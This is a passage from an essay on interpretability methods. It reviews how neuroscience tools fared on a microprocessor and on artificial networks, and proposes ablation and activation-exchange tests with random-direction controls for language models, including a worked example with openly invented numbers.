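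Tuning curves were more misleading. Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched on, then plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors seemed to prefer particular brightness levels, yet none of the five they show is directly involved in setting brightness.

Averaging transistor switching over regions of the chip gave signals much like the field potentials that electrodes record in brains. Their power fell with frequency roughly as a power law, and each region had its own rhythms. These may reflect real periodic activity, but they were by-products of the computation and did little to explain how information moved through the chip.

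Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity improves predictions of a second region that already use the second region's own past. On the chip, it correctly identified the decoder's effect on the status bits and on the registers, which store numbers, and the registers' effect on the accumulator, which holds results. But it also linked two independent parts of the decoder in Donkey Kong and missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall. The recorded regions matched known modules of the chip, an advantage that brain researchers rarely have.

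Finally, they reduced the activity of all transistors to six components, a number they chose by hand because it gave the most interpretable result. Of 25 known signals, the components closely matched the two phases of the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches were correct but don't explain how the chip decodes an instruction or adds two numbers.

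Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods reveal real structure but don't give a meaningful understanding of the chip. They add that lesions would have been far more informative if the researchers had also controlled exactly which code the chip was running. Language model researchers have that kind of control because they choose the text.

### How far the chip resembles a brain or a trained network

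*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist's blog essay, objects that engineers design each level of a computer separately, so a transistor needn't reflect anything about the game the computer is running. Development and learning shape a brain gradually as a whole, and training shapes a neural network the same way, so single units in these systems are more likely to relate to what the system does. The essay guesses that this is why researchers find so many interpretable units in language models.

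Coward (2024), in *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena*, also sees no direct resemblance between chips and brains. Engineers understand a chip because they can translate between several levels of description, from programs down to transistors, and Coward argues that brain research needs linked levels of its own. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, thinks the problem is worse for language models because they are much larger. However, Seol overstates the chip result by claiming that Granger causality failed to recover the chip's modules, since the analysis started from those modules and looked for influences between them.

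In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argues that trained networks are a better test bed for these tools than a chip. Their units combine weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do, and the analyst can't steer the analysis towards a known answer because nobody knows the answer in advance. Lindsay proposes judging a method by whether it leads to a hypothesis that holds up in a new experiment.

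Two follow-up studies show that lesions can mislead even when the researcher can lesion any part of the network. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a 19-unit network that played Space Invaders. Removing the output unit for "no action" hardly changed the score, but cutting only that unit's connection to itself lowered the score more than any other single cut. This connection inhibits the unit, and without it, one of the inputs overexcites the unit and the player freezes. Cutting that input as well restored the score. When Fakhar and Hilgetag averaged each unit's effect over many combinations of lesions, the "no action" unit was the most influential.

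Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, measured the true influences between transistors in the same chip by disturbing one transistor at a time. One transistor affected many others at one moment and barely any at another, so a lesion result holds only for the moments tested. When the chip ran Donkey Kong, Granger causality and plain correlation both identified the true influences poorly, with an average precision of 0.13 (1 is perfect). A transformer trained on known influences elsewhere in the chip reached 0.48.

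### Prediction without use

Suppose a later layer reads the activations only along a direction $w$, and an analyst has found a pattern along another direction $u$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, then

$$\text{covariance of the pattern with what the layer reads} = u^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\, w$$

$$\text{change in what the layer reads per unit of change along } u = u^{\mathsf T} w$$

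A pattern can predict what a model computes even when removing the pattern has no effect. For example, if two units have a correlation of 0.95 and a later layer reads only the first unit, the second unit closely predicts what the layer reads, but deleting it has no effect. Real layers read many directions and respond nonlinearly, but a pattern can still be predictive without having an effect whenever it shares a cause with something the model uses. Information can also stay in the residual stream after the model has finished using it.

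A unit with weak activity can also have a large effect on the output. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) analysed a 36-unit recurrent network that continued a chaotic series. One unit's activity never exceeded 0.007, yet it contributed substantially to the output because later operations amplified it. An analyst who keeps only the strongest components could discard such a unit.

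In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the grammatical information that a classifier can detect in its activations. They trained a linear classifier to recognise a grammatical property from the final activations, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until new classifiers failed. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. The classifier recognised the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Deleting this information changed BERT's accuracy only slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2% on unmasked words and from 57.7% to 56.9% on masked words. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy on unmasked words from 94.1% to 61.9%. BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which the deletion didn't affect.

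### Random removal as a control

Removing part of an activation vector can harm a model's predictions regardless of what that part represents, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with the original method and two others that change the activations less. One of them, mean projection, removes one direction per class, which runs from the average of all the other classes to the average of that class. The table shows word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% for the intact model.

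| Property removed | Original method | As many random directions | Mean projection | As many random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. The method had applied 779 and 765 projections to vectors of only 768 numbers, so little information could remain after either kind of removal. Mean projection needed only 41 and 45 projections. Both it and LEACE, the other less destructive method, passed the control for all three properties.

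Removing the same number of random directions may remove less variance, however. In a space of $d$ dimensions, $k$ random directions contain on average a fraction $k/d$ of the variance, which is about 5% for 41 directions out of 768. The directions between class averages may contain much more, and this alone could make removing them more harmful.

Another control restores the deleted labels to the model and retrains its output stage. For grammatical relations, this raised accuracy to 96.8% after mean projection but only 87.1% after the original method, which had evidently also destroyed other information. Elazar and colleagues found that the added labels and retraining improve even an intact model by 3–4 points, so full recovery would mean an accuracy of about 97–98%.

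A single random draw of directions isn't enough for a comparison. According to *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), a model that kept only three random directions could perform as well as the original or far worse, depending on the draw. An analyst who drew a set that hurts performance could wrongly dismiss a pattern that the model uses.

### A procedure for language models

1. Express the pattern as something that can be edited, such as a direction, a subspace, a frequency band or a set of units. Estimate it on texts that the test will not use.
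2. Write down in advance which behaviour should change, and which should not.
3. Remove the pattern, or exchange it between two runs, using only the current and earlier tokens. Then run the remaining layers on the edited vectors. (The deletion of persistent features from recorded vectors skipped this last step.)
4. Repeat the edit with many random parts of the same size and variance, taken from the same layer. (The steering with features that promote or suppress "wait" lacked this control.)
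5. Train a new classifier on later layers to check whether the information is really gone.

Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the pattern, and let $\bar h_t$ be the positional mean. Removal and exchange are then

$$h'_t = h_t - UU^{\mathsf T}(h_t - \bar h_t)$$

$$h'_{A,t} = h_{A,t} + UU^{\mathsf T}(h_{B,t} - h_{A,t})$$

Here $A$ is the run that receives the edit and $B$ is the run that supplies the new values. For a set of units, $U$ selects those units. To remove only slow changes, the analyst puts a running average of $h_t - \bar h_t$ in the bracket of the first equation instead of using a Fourier filter, which would use later tokens. Under teacher forcing, the running average can come from an ordinary run, because the edit doesn't affect later positions in the same layer.

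The advantage of exchange is that the inserted values come from real text. To test a topic signal, one can write two openings of equal length, one about football and one about cooking, and continue both with the same words. The exchange should include the openings, or later layers can still draw the original topic from them. The outcome could be the log-probability of "goal" minus that of "oven" at a point where either word fits. Suppose this difference is 3 after the football opening and −3 after the cooking opening. If it falls to −1 when the football run receives the cooking component, the exchange has moved the prediction two thirds of the way to the cooking value. An exchange between two football openings should change the difference very little.

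### A worked example with invented numbers

An analyst finds ten directions in layer 12 of a 24-layer model along which activations change slowly, and claims that they carry the topic of the text. These directions contain 15% of the layer's variance, while ten random directions in its 1,024-dimensional activation space would contain about 1%. To get random sets with similar variance for comparison, the analyst draws directions weighted towards the layer's principal components and perpendicular to the slow directions, and keeps the first 99 sets of ten that contain between 14% and 16%.

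The analyst then labels the tokens using the unaltered model. A token is topic-dependent if the model predicts it better after an opening from another text on the same topic than after an opening on a different topic. The comparison group contains other tokens that are equally hard to predict, so both groups have an average loss of 2.0 nats. The table shows four possible results as increases in loss. The figures for random directions are averages over the 99 sets.

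| Result | Slow directions: topic tokens | Slow directions: other tokens | Random directions: topic tokens | Random directions: other tokens | Claim about topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | Supported |
| B | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.05 | Refuted as a specific role |
| C | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.05 | Open |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 | Refuted or open |

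In result A, the typical probability of the correct topic-dependent token falls from 13.5% to 9.1%. The extra loss on topic tokens is $0.40 - 0.05 = 0.35$ nats for the slow directions and 0.01 nats for the random ones. If none of the 99 random sets reaches 0.35, the probability of such a result by chance is about 0.01. The difference should also persist when the analyst resamples whole texts.

Result B means the model needs these directions for prediction in general. In result C, any removal of this size worsens predictions of topic-dependent tokens, so the test can't show whether the slow directions are special.

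The interpretation of result D depends on the classifier check. If a classifier can still recognise the topic in later layers, the model had another copy of the topic or worked it out again from the words, and the claim remains unresolved. If the classifier can no longer recognise the topic there, the exchange test also has no effect, and there are enough texts to rule out even a small increase in loss, then the later layers don't use the slow directions to predict topic-dependent words, even if the topic can be accurately predicted from those directions.

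### Damage does not confirm the description

Even result A doesn't show that slowness matters, because removing the ten directions also removes any fast changes along them, and the model might rely on those. A part can be essential without doing what an analyst's description says, as with the chip's 1,560 transistors that every game needs and perhaps the "synergistic" attention heads.

Testing the description itself requires an edit whose expected effect differs between that description and its rivals. For the slow topic signal, the analyst can replace the activation along the ten directions with its value from 20 tokens earlier in the same text. If the signal is slow, this should raise the loss only slightly while the topic stays the same, and more just after it changes. Suppose removing the signal raises the loss on topic-dependent tokens by 0.40 nats. In single-topic passages, an increase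 of 0.05 nats from the outdated values would support the description, whereas an increase of 0.35 would mean that the model depends on up-to-date information from those directions.

A similar test for a claimed 12-token rhythm is to delay it by six tokens, which turns its peaks into troughs but keeps its strength. The delay requires only values from earlier tokens. If the model uses the timing of the rhythm, its predictions should get worse at the positions where the peaks normally help. If only the average level along that direction matters, the delay should make almost no difference.
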